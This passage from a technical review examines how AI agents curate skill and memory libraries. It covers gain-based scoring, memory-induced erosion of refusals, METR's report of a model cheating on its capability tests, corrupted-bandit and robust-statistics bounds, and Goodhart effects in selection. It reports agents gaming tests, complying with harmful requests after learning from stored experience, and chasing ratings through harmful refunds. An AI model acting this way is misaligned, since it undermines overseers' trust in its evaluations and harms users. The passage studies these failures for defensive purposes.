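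The right rule therefore depends on who is curating. An agent with one fixed model and a steady supply of similar tasks mainly needs to identify what helps, and the gain measures that. ASSAY was designed for this kind of library. A hub can't see its users' tasks and serves models of differing ability, so it needs to measure what a model would lose, and to do so separately for each model. Across four models, the unaided rule gave conflicting verdicts on 37% of skills.

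The gain is also the better basis for ranking skills. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* objects that absolute scores mix up the quality of a skill with the strength of the agent and the leniency of the judge, and Wang and colleagues agree. However, a ranking by gain needs many tasks. They found that the gain's reliability between two tasks for the same skill was only 0.15, compared with 0.41 for the unaided score. The difficulty of a skill's tasks affects the aided and unaided scores together, so subtracting one from the other removes that effect and leaves mostly noise.

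Even 0.41 is low. The researchers estimate that the unaided rule would misclassify about 16% of skills with three runs of one task, but about 11% with one run of each of three different tasks.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent fails. Wang and colleagues also ran SkillsBench tasks with skills that a search system had picked from a public collection. The agent passed both with and without the skills in 6% of comparisons and failed both ways in 77%. On tasks this hard, a gain of zero nearly always means the agent failed both ways, so a curator that took it as a sign of mastery would usually be wrong.

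### When success leaves out safety

A skill's score can also measure task performance accurately but miss the damage done along the way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that drifts into harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. One of the paper's experiments tested whether stored experience alone could cause this, with no change to the model's weights.

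A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled its experience into written strategies. The model then received 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

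The prompt with the strategies also told the model to learn from and use them, so some of the change may come from that instruction or from the longer prompt. Telling the model that memories were for reference only, and that it must decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories drawn only from harmless tasks. Harmful requests then succeeded more often with all seven models they tested. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. In a control that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible for the increase. After reading the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, they concluded that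 agents mostly learned from the memories how to continue a task and seldom when to stop.

The memories in these experiments came from legitimate work, and none of them needed to be unhelpful for its task. A curator that scored them on coding or web tasks would have had no reason to remove them.

Sometimes the success score favours the harmful choice. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures before it answered a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices like this in more than 60% of cases, and none of the seven models did so without the history. The researchers wrote the histories to reward the wrong action, so the result measures how readily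 models follow such a record, not how often real records look like that.

They also ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Because the result comes from one reported run and ten test requests, it illustrates the mechanism more than it measures it.

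Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, isolated the effect of biased ratings. They simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and marked down safe answers that took more time or money, then stored the agent's answers and the ratings as new memories. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering questions, the share of unsafe answers rose from 85% to 89% over three rounds. Without the ratings, it fell from 84% to 81%. The ratings made a difference of about eight points by the last round, but most answers were unsafe from the start because the researchers had planted misleading entries in the memory.

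### Whether safety memories fade

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues, claims that an agent that selects memories purely for task performance gradually loses the ones that keep it safe. Its example is a memory that tells the agent not to run a user's code outside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do no damage. This memory has little bearing on most tasks, so it gets low scores and the agent eventually drops it.

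A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 1% of tasks contain code that would do damage outside a sandbox. On those tasks, the memory lowers the recorded success rate from 80% to 10%, because a run in which the agent stops counts as a failure. On the other 99% it lowers success by two points, because the precautions use up time. The measured gain is:

0.99 × (−0.02) + 0.01 × (−0.70) ≈ −0.027

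Given enough trials, a rule that removes negative gains would delete this memory, and so would a rule that removes gains in a band of 0.10 around zero. The unaided rule would also delete it if the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time without it. In 1,000 tasks, the memory would have prevented seven harmful runs and lost about 20 ordinary successes. Most operators would accept that trade, but a success score counts it as 27 losses.

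The survey by Lin and colleagues presents the loss of safety memories as an established pattern, but it relies on Shao and colleagues, who added memories and never tested removing any. In their coding experiment, the agent had no stored memories beforehand, so it had no safety memory to lose. Its refusals came from the model's training, and the new strategies weakened them. Lin and colleagues also say that researchers have done relatively little work on direct attacks on the step that merges and prunes memories.

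The closest measurement comes from a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They added memories of harmful requests to the agent's store and controlled by hand whether those memories showed refusal, compliance or a mix. With GPT-4o, memories of refusing limited the rise in successful attacks, but they also lowered success on harmless tasks because the agent began to refuse too often. This supports two links in the survey's argument, that safety memories can protect the agent and that they can lower its success rate. A curator that counted only successes might therefore delete them. The experiment had no such curator, so it can't show whether one would delete the memories, or how quickly.

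One way to prevent the loss is to test safety separately. Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on any changed component before the agent uses it. Wang and colleagues mention a published rule for robots and other physical agents that removes part of a skill only if performance stays within a margin and no protected effect appears. Exempting every safety memory from removal would be easier, but it would also keep the memories that make the agent refuse harmless requests.

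## The case for worst-case guarantees, and what they bound

A curator can also assume that someone has chosen part of its evidence to mislead it. An average error rate is then a poor guide, because that person will put false results where they change decisions. The curator needs a limit on the damage that holds wherever the false results are.

That someone may be the agent itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

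The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs. Its usual method counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

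METR knew which runs looked suspicious, but the model may also have cheated in ways that METR missed. If so, those runs counted as successes in all three estimates, and even 11.3 hours may be too high.

Outsiders may also tamper with results, though the evidence is indirect. The closest precedents are click fraud and fake reviews, which distort the ratings that advertising and recommendation systems learn from.

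A time horizon is unusually easy to distort because it comes from a curve fitted across tasks of different lengths, so a few runs on the longest tasks can change it a lot. A pass rate is harder to distort. If 5% of a skill's runs are suspect, counting them all as passes instead of failures raises its pass rate by exactly five percentage points. Those runs can't change it by more than that, and the guarantees for pass/fail results depend on this limit.

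### A bound for pass/fail results

Suppose an agent has N items with n results each, and an adversary alters at most a fraction ε of each item's results. The adversary may read every result before deciding which to change. Changing one result moves an item's recorded pass rate by 1/n, so changing εn of them moves it by at most ε.

Chance adds a second error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of independent results, limits the probability that an item's genuine results average more than t away from its true pass rate:

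probability ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The probability that this happens to at least one of the N items is at most N times as large. We set 2N exp(−2nt²) equal to δ, the risk the curator will accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N recorded pass rates then lie within this distance of the true ones:

ε + sqrt(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent and the curator fixes the number of trials in advance. The table gives the bound for 100 items and a 5% risk.

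| Results per item | No tampering | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With 400 results per item and ε = 0.05, every recorded rate is within about 0.15 of the truth. More trials can reduce this error towards 0.05 but no further, because the number of false results grows in proportion to the log's length. If the cut-off is 0.45, a curator using a margin of 0.15 can confidently call a skill harmful only when its recorded pass rate is below 0.30, and useful only when the rate is above 0.60.

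No analysis of the log can remove the last 0.05. Suppose two skills have true pass rates of 0.52 and 0.44. The adversary changes 4% of the first skill's results from pass to fail and 4% of the second's from fail to pass, so both have a recorded pass rate of 0.48. If the true rates were swapped, the adversary could produce the same two records. A curator that sees only the records can't tell these cases apart, so whatever rule it uses, in one of them it will pick the worse skill at least half the time. The same argument applies to any two items whose true pass rates differ by less than 2ε.

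A gain rule is twice as exposed, because the adversary can lower the aided pass rate by ε and raise the unaided rate by ε, which changes the gain by 2ε. At ε = 0.05, the change is 0.10, the half-width of ASSAY's retirement band, so a skill with a true gain of nearly 0.20 could be measured inside the band. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's skills had measured effects inside it, so a curator guarding against this adversary couldn't establish whether any of them helped.

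Ordinary errors are seldom as harmful as the worst case. Shang and Yang flipped 20% of labels at random, and their agent did as well as before. In the worst case, with ε = 0.20, any two skills less than 40 points apart could swap ranks. A curator that required margins this wide to guard against random noise would hardly ever remove anything.

### When the adversary chooses its targets

The bound above limits how much of each item's record the adversary can alter. Suppose the limit applies to the whole log instead, so that the adversary can put all its changes where it likes. The log has nN results, and the adversary can change εnN of them. Reversing the decision on an item whose pass rate is at least Δ from the cut-off takes at least Δn changes. If we ignore sampling error, the number of such decisions it can reverse is therefore at most:

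εnN / (Δn) = εN / Δ

With 100 skills, 400 results each and ε = 0.01, the adversary can change 400 of the 40,000 results. Reversing the decision on a skill 0.20 from the cut-off takes 80 changes, so the adversary can reverse five such decisions. If it had to spread the changes evenly, each skill would get four, too few to reverse any of these decisions.

The same 400 changes could also rewrite one skill's entire record, giving a skill that has never worked a pass rate of 100%. If N items have equally long records, a share ε of the whole log can make up a share εN of one item's record, up to all of it. In a public hub with 100,000 such skills, falsifying 0.001% of the log could therefore replace one skill's whole record. An operator who knows only that 99.9% of the results are genuine has no guarantee about any particular skill's record.

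The limit of five also depends on every skill having 400 results. New skills have fewer, so their decisions take far fewer changes to reverse. A skill with 20 results that is 0.20 from the cut-off takes four changes, so a budget of 400 could reverse the decisions on 100 such skills. *Ratchet* requires at least 100 trials before retirement to guard against chance error, which also means that getting a good skill retired takes 20 changes instead of four.

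The number of wrong decisions tells us little about how much the agent's performance falls, but a similar calculation bounds that too. Suppose the cut-off equals the model's unaided pass rate. A wrong decision on a skill at distance d from the cut-off then lowers the pass rate by d on the tasks that use the skill, and the adversary needs dn changes to cause it. Since the adversary has εnN changes, the distances of all the skills whose decisions it reverses add up to at most εN. If the agent uses every skill equally often, its overall pass rate falls by at most ε, or one percentage point in this example.

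This limit can fail when some skills are used more than others. Suppose one skill serves 30% of the tasks and raises their pass rate from 45% to 75%, but the curator keeps only 400 results for it, as for every other skill. The adversary can get it deleted by altering 120 results, 0.3% of the log, and the agent's overall pass rate falls by nine points. If the curator kept every result instead, the most used skills would have the longest records, and the loss again could not exceed the share of results altered. The calculation covers only losses in the pass rate, so it does not bound the kind of harm that safety memories prevent.

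### Contamination models and robust averages

The mathematics of false data goes back to a 1964 article by the statistician Peter Huber, reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992). In his model, each observation comes from the true distribution F with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution G with probability ε:

observed distribution = (1 − ε)F + εG

G can be anything. Huber took F to be normal and looked for the estimate of its centre that performs best under the least favourable G as the amount of data grows. His answer is a compromise between the mean and the median. It treats observations near the centre as the mean does, but limits the influence of distant ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the article with founding the theory of how statistical methods behave when their assumptions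 are only approximately true.

For pass/fail results, Huber's model gives a recorded rate of (1 − ε)p + εg, where g is the pass rate the adversary chooses. If p is 0.50 and ε is 0.05, the recorded rate lies between 0.475 and 0.525. This range is half as wide as the earlier range of 0.45 to 0.55 because chance now decides which results the adversary replaces, and about half of those already have the value it wants.

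A lenient judge fits this model exactly. If it passes 30% of failures, the reported pass rate is the same as if 30% of all results, chosen regardless of outcome, had been set to pass. The worst-case bounds therefore cover judge bias, but at ε = 0.30 they are too wide to be of much use.

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes three adversaries by what they know and control. An oblivious adversary fixes its false data in advance. A prescient adversary sees every genuine result, past and future, before choosing replacements, but chance still determines which results it can replace. A malicious adversary can also make the replacements fall on particular results, such as a skill's failures. Someone who edits a curator's log is a malicious adversary. Altschuler and colleagues found that the ability to target results makes the problem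 worse by at most a factor of about two, in line with the doubling from 0.025 to 0.05 in the example above.

For many kinds of data, the usual defence is to replace the mean with the median. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a survey of academic salaries, where salaries might range from zero to a million dollars. If a tenth of the answers are false, the mean can move by about $100,000. The median moves much less, because many true salaries lie close to it.

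This works only if the true data are dense around the median, which their theorems assume. Pass/fail data contain only zeros and ones. The median is 1 for every skill that passes more than half its trials, so it is the same for a pass rate of 51% as for one of 99%. When the pass rate is close to one half, a handful of altered results will switch the median from 0 to 1.

Trimming doesn't help either, because a false pass looks like any other pass, so there are no outliers to remove. If a curator discards the highest 5% and lowest 5% of results, a recorded pass rate of 0.55 becomes 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, whether or not some of the results are false. The plain average is already robust here, since corrupting a fraction ε of results between 0 and 1 can move their mean by no more than ε.

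Medians are more useful when the false results are concentrated among a few users. Suppose a skill that truly passes half its trials has 400 results, 20 from each of 20 users, and the curator takes the median of the users' pass rates. If two users report only passes, the mean rises by 0.05, while the median moves up by about one place among the 20 rates. But an adversary who can change one result from every user can raise all 20 rates, and therefore the median, by 0.05. Medians also suit measurements such as running time or cost, where a single false value can be enormous.

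### Finding the best skill on contaminated results

Altschuler and colleagues were mainly interested in best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options with as few trials as possible. It resembles a curator's choice between competing skills. For each option, they define an unavoidable error U, which remains however much data the learner collects. The true gap between the best option and another then matters less than the effective gap:

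effective gap = true gap − U for the best option − U for the other

The analysis assumes that the effective gap is positive, since otherwise the task is impossible. The number of trials needed to rule out an option is roughly proportional to one over the square of its effective gap. For pass rates and a malicious adversary, U is ε. With ε at 0.05, a true gap of 0.20 becomes an effective gap of 0.10, so ruling out the worse skill takes about four times as many trials as it would with clean results. A true gap of 0.12 shrinks to 0.02 and takes about 36 times as many.

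Their main theorems compare medians, but this part applies to any measure that trials can estimate to within U. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat means directly in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*. They assume sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Pass/fail results meet this condition.

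A standard elimination method tests all the remaining options in turn and drops those that fall clearly behind the current leader. It needs little change to work on contaminated results. Several faster methods can't be adapted as easily, because they can drop the best option as long as something nearly as good survives each round. On clean data these losses stay small in total, but contamination can hide a loss of up to 2ε in every round. A curator that compares each new skill only with the one it would replace has the same weakness. At ε = 0.02, each replacement could be 0.04 worse than the skill it replaces without this being visible in the records, and after five replacements the pass rate could be 0.20 lower.

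According to *Best of both worlds* (2026), best-arm identification is so difficult when an adversary can choose every result that a very conservative approach is close to the best possible.

### Bandits with a fixed amount of corruption

So far ε has been a share of the results, so the number of false results grows with the total. Work on corrupted bandits instead gives the adversary a fixed budget. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would have by always picking the best one. An agent that chooses among N skills for the same kind of task faces this problem.

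Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, define the budget C as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any option's result in that round. With pass/fail results, C is the number of rounds in which the adversary changes at least one result. The adversary knows the learner's past choices, the probability that the learner will choose each option and the genuine results of the current round, but not which option the learner will draw. The genuine results lie between 0 and 1 and come from distributions that never change, which excludes skills that become outdated.

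The usual elimination method fails badly here. It relies on a small number of early results, and an adversary that corrupts those can make it drop the best option. Since it never tries that option again, it never finds out. Lykouris and colleagues show that, if the learner knows an upper limit on C, it can prevent this by widening the margin of error around each option's average to

sqrt(ln(2NT/δ) / n) + C/n

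where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times it has tried the option. The form is the same as before, with C/n in place of ε. If C is 20, the second term is 0.05 after 400 trials but only 0.002 after 10,000. More data can therefore overcome a fixed budget, though it can't overcome a fixed share. A single burst of fake reviews is a fixed budget. A judge that favours certain skills, or an agent that cheats in one run out of 20, corrupts a fixed share.

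When C is unknown, the learner can run several copies of the elimination method side by side, using the first for about half the rounds, the next for a quarter, and so on. A copy that handles one round in 64 also receives about one in 64 of the corrupted results, so for some copy the corruption is negligible. When a copy eliminates an option, every copy that is used more often drops it too. This protection comes with higher regret, in which the corruption term is N times C, multiplied by one over the gap for each worse option.

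*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced that term to N times C. With ten skills, gaps of 0.1 and 50 corrupted rounds, it falls from 45,000 lost successes to 500, leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm works in stages of increasing length. In each stage it tries the options that look worse less often, but it never drops one permanently. It judges options only on results from the previous stage, so early corruption loses its influence. The adversary has the same powers as before and must still commit itself before the learner draws an option.

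These results describe how losses grow, and their constants are large. For ten skills, a million tasks and a 5% risk of failure, the published settings require about 10,600 trials of each skill in the first stage alone, more than most agents will ever collect. A curator can still use the design, which gives rejected items occasional trials and lets old evidence expire.

Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor N could be removed in general. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists a 2021 result that removes it, giving a bound of the ordinary regret plus C. The paper also gives a bound for learners that can update their choices only in batches, as a curator working in rounds does. There, the loss from corruption grows with the number of trials as well as with C. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed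 Bandits* (2025) presents a method that also needs no knowledge of C and whose regret matches the known lower bounds with and without corruption.

Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two options, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. If the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can do no better than chance and loses C/2 successes on average.

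The assumption that the adversary commits first is doubtful for curation, because anyone who edits a log can see which skill the agent used. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) studies an adversary that acts after seeing the learner's choice. Many bandit algorithms give extra weight to results from rarely chosen options to make up for their scarcity. If the agent uses a skill in 1% of rounds, each result from that skill counts 100 times, so an adversary that waits for those rounds multiplies the effect of each false result by 100. The paper avoids this by estimating rewards differently, and the loss from corruption is again proportional to C, but the learner must know C.

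### Why some limit on the adversary is necessary

All of these guarantees restrict the adversary. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that no useful guarantee is possible without some restriction. They studied agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1 as they move among states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which can differ because of a sensor fault, a software bug or the agent's own interference. If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

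The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. A state with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the second, and the corruption in the second world makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds average one half per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. A curator has the same difficulty with a skill that passes 80% of its recorded trials. The skill could be good and the judge honest, or the skill could succeed 20% of the time and the judge reverse every verdict.

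Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most m states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the states open to corruption have a true reward of one half or more. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward can still get almost the worst possible outcome, because that state may be corrupt. An agent that allows for corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do equally badly. It has no evidence about which states are corrupt, so an adversary can corrupt the state the agent will prefer.

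Their remedy is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold t. Let S be the number of states. Under the assumption about high rewards, at least (1 − t)S states reach the threshold. At most m of those are corrupt, and at worst they are worth nothing. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least:

t × [1 − m / ((1 − t)S)]

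This is largest when t = 1 − √(m/S), and the regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(m/S))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. It rises quickly, to 0.19 when 1% are corrupt and 0.40 when 5% are.

A curator could use this method to pick a default skill for a type of task, but the assumption that high rewards are common is unlikely to hold. With 0.1% corruption, the threshold is about 0.97, and the proof requires about 3% of the library to reach it. A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. If five skills have recorded pass rates of at least 0.90 and one of the five records is false, a random choice among them has an expected true pass rate of at least 0.90 × 4/5 = 0.72, whereas the top scorer could be the skill with the false record and have a true pass rate of zero.

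Quantilisation doesn't help with retention. A curator that keeps every skill above the threshold makes no random choice, so it always keeps the skill with the false record.

Additional sources of evidence can do more. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from somewhere known to be free of corruption, which amounts to a trusted evaluation. It can also learn the reward by majority vote if it observes it from more than 2m places and at most m of them are corrupt, so two honest judges could outvote one dishonest judge. But the theorem requires the two honest judges to be right every time, and the three judges in *SkillTV-Bench* each passed more than half of the failures they saw.

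### When the corrupted share is unknown

Most of these formulas require the contaminated proportion, ε, which *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) acknowledges is usually not available in practice. A curator can't infer it from a plain list of passes and failures, because a record of 300 passes in 400 trials looks the same whether none of the passes is false or 100 of them are. A curator that assumes ε = 0.01 when the true value is 0.10 will be far too confident in its decisions.

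One reply is that good estimates don't require knowing ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general way to convert a method that needs a tight upper bound on ε into one that needs no bound and is about as accurate. A related technique, Lepski's method, computes an estimate and a margin of error for each of a range of assumed corruption levels, then chooses the lowest level whose estimate agrees, within their margins, with the estimates for all higher levels.

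Experiments give this reply some support. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested five methods on data with 20% corruption, while varying the corruption rate they assumed from 1% to 46%. For four of them, performance barely changed with the assumed rate. The fifth was similarly stable when the assumed rate was too high, but got worse when it was too low.

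These results don't solve the curator's problem. The curator can already compute an estimate, the plain pass rate, without knowing ε, but it lacks a margin around that estimate and so can't tell which decisions are safe. Several recent papers prove that not knowing ε degrades margins far more than estimates. For the mean of normally distributed data, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows that an interval valid for any ε must be exponentially wider than one that can use the true value.

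Not knowing ε makes confidence intervals wider even when the adversary is weaker. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that the adversary can shift the averages of some observations but can't see or control the random noise in them. In this setting, not knowing ε doesn't affect how fast the best estimate improves with more data. If the amount of noise is also unknown, no valid interval can shrink faster than n to the power −1/8. At that rate, halving the interval's width takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times in ordinary statistics.

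*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds a similar divide for pass rates. Intervals follow directly from the error bound when ε is known, but are fundamentally harder to construct when it isn't. The paper covers counts of successes over groups of trials, where false data can at least make some groups look odd. By October 2026, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) had taken up the problem for many measurements at once.

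The bandit methods that don't need C are more useful because their losses depend on the corruption that actually occurs, so the losses are small when there is little corruption. But the operator still can't find out how large the loss was or which rejected skills were good.

A curator can also calculate how many false results it would take to reverse each decision. Under *Ratchet*'s rule, a skill with a recorded pass rate of 0.30 over 400 trials would stay if about 60 more of its results were passes. A skill at 0.44 would need only five more. The operator then only has to judge whether 60 false failures, or five, are plausible, and doesn't need to know ε. The curator could retire the first skill and merely hide the second until more results arrive. METR's three estimates similarly show how much the conclusion depends on the doubtful runs.

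An operator can sometimes limit ε in advance. If no account may supply more than 1% of any skill's results, three colluding accounts control at most 3% of that skill's record, even if the skill makes up little of the whole log. This cap prevents an adversary from taking over one item's record with a modest number of changes. The cap doesn't help when the agent produces the false results, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, because the agent takes part in every run.

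## Does stricter selection make the result worse?

A curator can select more strictly by raising its threshold, keeping fewer items or choosing the best from a larger pool. People who see chance as the main problem expect this to bring diminishing benefits, while those who worry about Goodhart's law expect it to lower true quality past some point. Either can be right, depending mainly on whether an item's error is related to its true value.

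### The best of 10 and the best of 100

Suppose the true effects of a library's items are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread (0.05) and measurement noise (0.10) as in the earlier example of regression to the mean. The best scorer among 10 items measures about +0.17 on average and has a true effect of about +0.03. Among 100 items, the best scorer measures about +0.28 and has a true effect of about +0.06. Among 1,000, the figures are +0.36 and +0.07. The best scorer's true effect rises with each tenfold increase in the number of items, though by less each time.

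Now give every item a 1% chance of being inflated, meaning that it scores +0.5 although its true effect is −0.2. A skill that tells the agent to edit the test file could be one example. Ordinary items almost never score +0.5, so an inflated item wins whenever the pool contains one. With N candidates, the winner's expected true effect is therefore:

0.99^N × (true effect of the best ordinary item) − 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^N)

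The expected effect is highest with five or six candidates, at about +0.015. It falls to about +0.01 with 10 candidates and is negative from 19 on, reaching about −0.11 with 100.

This is not visible in the scores. The winner's expected score rises from about 0.20 with 10 candidates to 0.42 with 100. Across the whole library, the correlation between score and true effect is still positive, at about 0.23, compared with 0.45 without inflated items. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a model gives its worst answer only 2% of the time but a flawed reward ranks that answer highest. Training the model on the reward makes that answer more common.

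When inflated items are rarer, selection has to be stricter before it does harm, but the harm still occurs. If only one item in 1,000 is inflated, the highest-scoring item out of 100 has an expected true effect of about +0.03, but the highest-scoring out of 300 has a slightly negative one.

### When errors have nothing to do with quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad items have the same chance of any given error. They study G among the items with the highest M as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful.

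| Goal | Independent error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with M among the kept items falls very slowly to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal levels off above its average, and the correlation becomes exactly zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average, and the correlation turns negative |
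| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation turns negative |

A normal error is so unlikely to be huge that a very high score still suggests a good item as well as a lucky one. Under a power law, very large errors are common enough that a single one can explain the score, whatever the item is worth. (The power-law results require an error with finite variance.)

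A falling correlation does not by itself show that stricter selection does harm. In the library without inflated items, the correlation is 0.45 across all items and only about 0.15 among the top 1%, yet the top 1% have the best true effects on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

Other selection rules give similar results. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a rule that keeps every item scoring above a threshold. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, which has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept items approaches the average over all items. If the error's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the kept items' average grows without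 limit. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found the same division when a curator picks the highest-scoring of N items and true values are bounded. As N grows, the expected true value of the chosen item approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, and the overall average if they are heavy-tailed.

Errors that are independent of an item's quality can therefore cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't make it worse than choosing at random. Given the same error, a better item always gets a higher score, so it has at least as good a chance of passing a threshold or ranking first.

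El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb based on the power-law case. A curator shouldn't keep a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, the curator should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for normally distributed errors. At a correlation of 0.45, the formula gives a share of about 200%, which rules out any selection, although choosing the best of 100 works well in that library.

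### When worse items get larger errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence. In one case, the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal among the kept items is approximately:

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They conclude that selection keeps raising the goal if a is greater than b. The library above fails this condition (a is 0.0025 and b is 0.01), but the condition is stricter than necessary. The denominator is the variance of M, which is positive, so only the sign of a + c matters. Here, a + c is negative when the correlation between true effect and error is below −0.5. At −0.8, a score 0.10 higher goes with a true effect about 0.03 lower. A correlation that negative would require a judge with a strong and consistent preference for worse items.

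A few extreme errors can do the same damage without such a judge. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and items with a low goal are more likely to have a huge error. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the kept items falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a bad item.

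El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal can even fall without limit as selection gets stricter when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. A curator could therefore establish that its judge is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad items, and still select terrible ones.

Gui and colleagues show that normal errors can also make the best of N worse than a random choice, if the noise is greatest for the worst items. This could easily happen in a library where new skills have few trials. Suppose 90 skills, with the usual spread of true effects, have had 400 trials each, and ten new skills, all with a true effect of −0.05, have had only ten trials each. The best of the new skills will score about +0.19 on average and the best of the 90 about +0.14, so a curator that promotes the top scorer will usually promote a harmful skill. Shrinking each score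 according to its number of trials, or requiring a minimum number, prevents this. Neither helps against an inflated item, whose score stays high however many trials it gets.

### Where true reward has risen and then fallen

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured such a fall in 2022. The researchers used one large reward model, a model trained to score answers, as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained other reward models on its verdicts. They then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that a trained model scored highest. As n grew, the stand-in's score for the chosen answers rose at first and later fell. The curve fitted this formula, where A and B are constants:

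score = d(A − Bd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. According to the formula, the benefit disappears when d reaches twice its value at the peak. If the benefit peaks at ten answers, choosing from about 740 is no better than taking one at random.

Independent normal noise would have produced a steady rise, so the researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The fall was smaller for reward models with more parameters or more training data.

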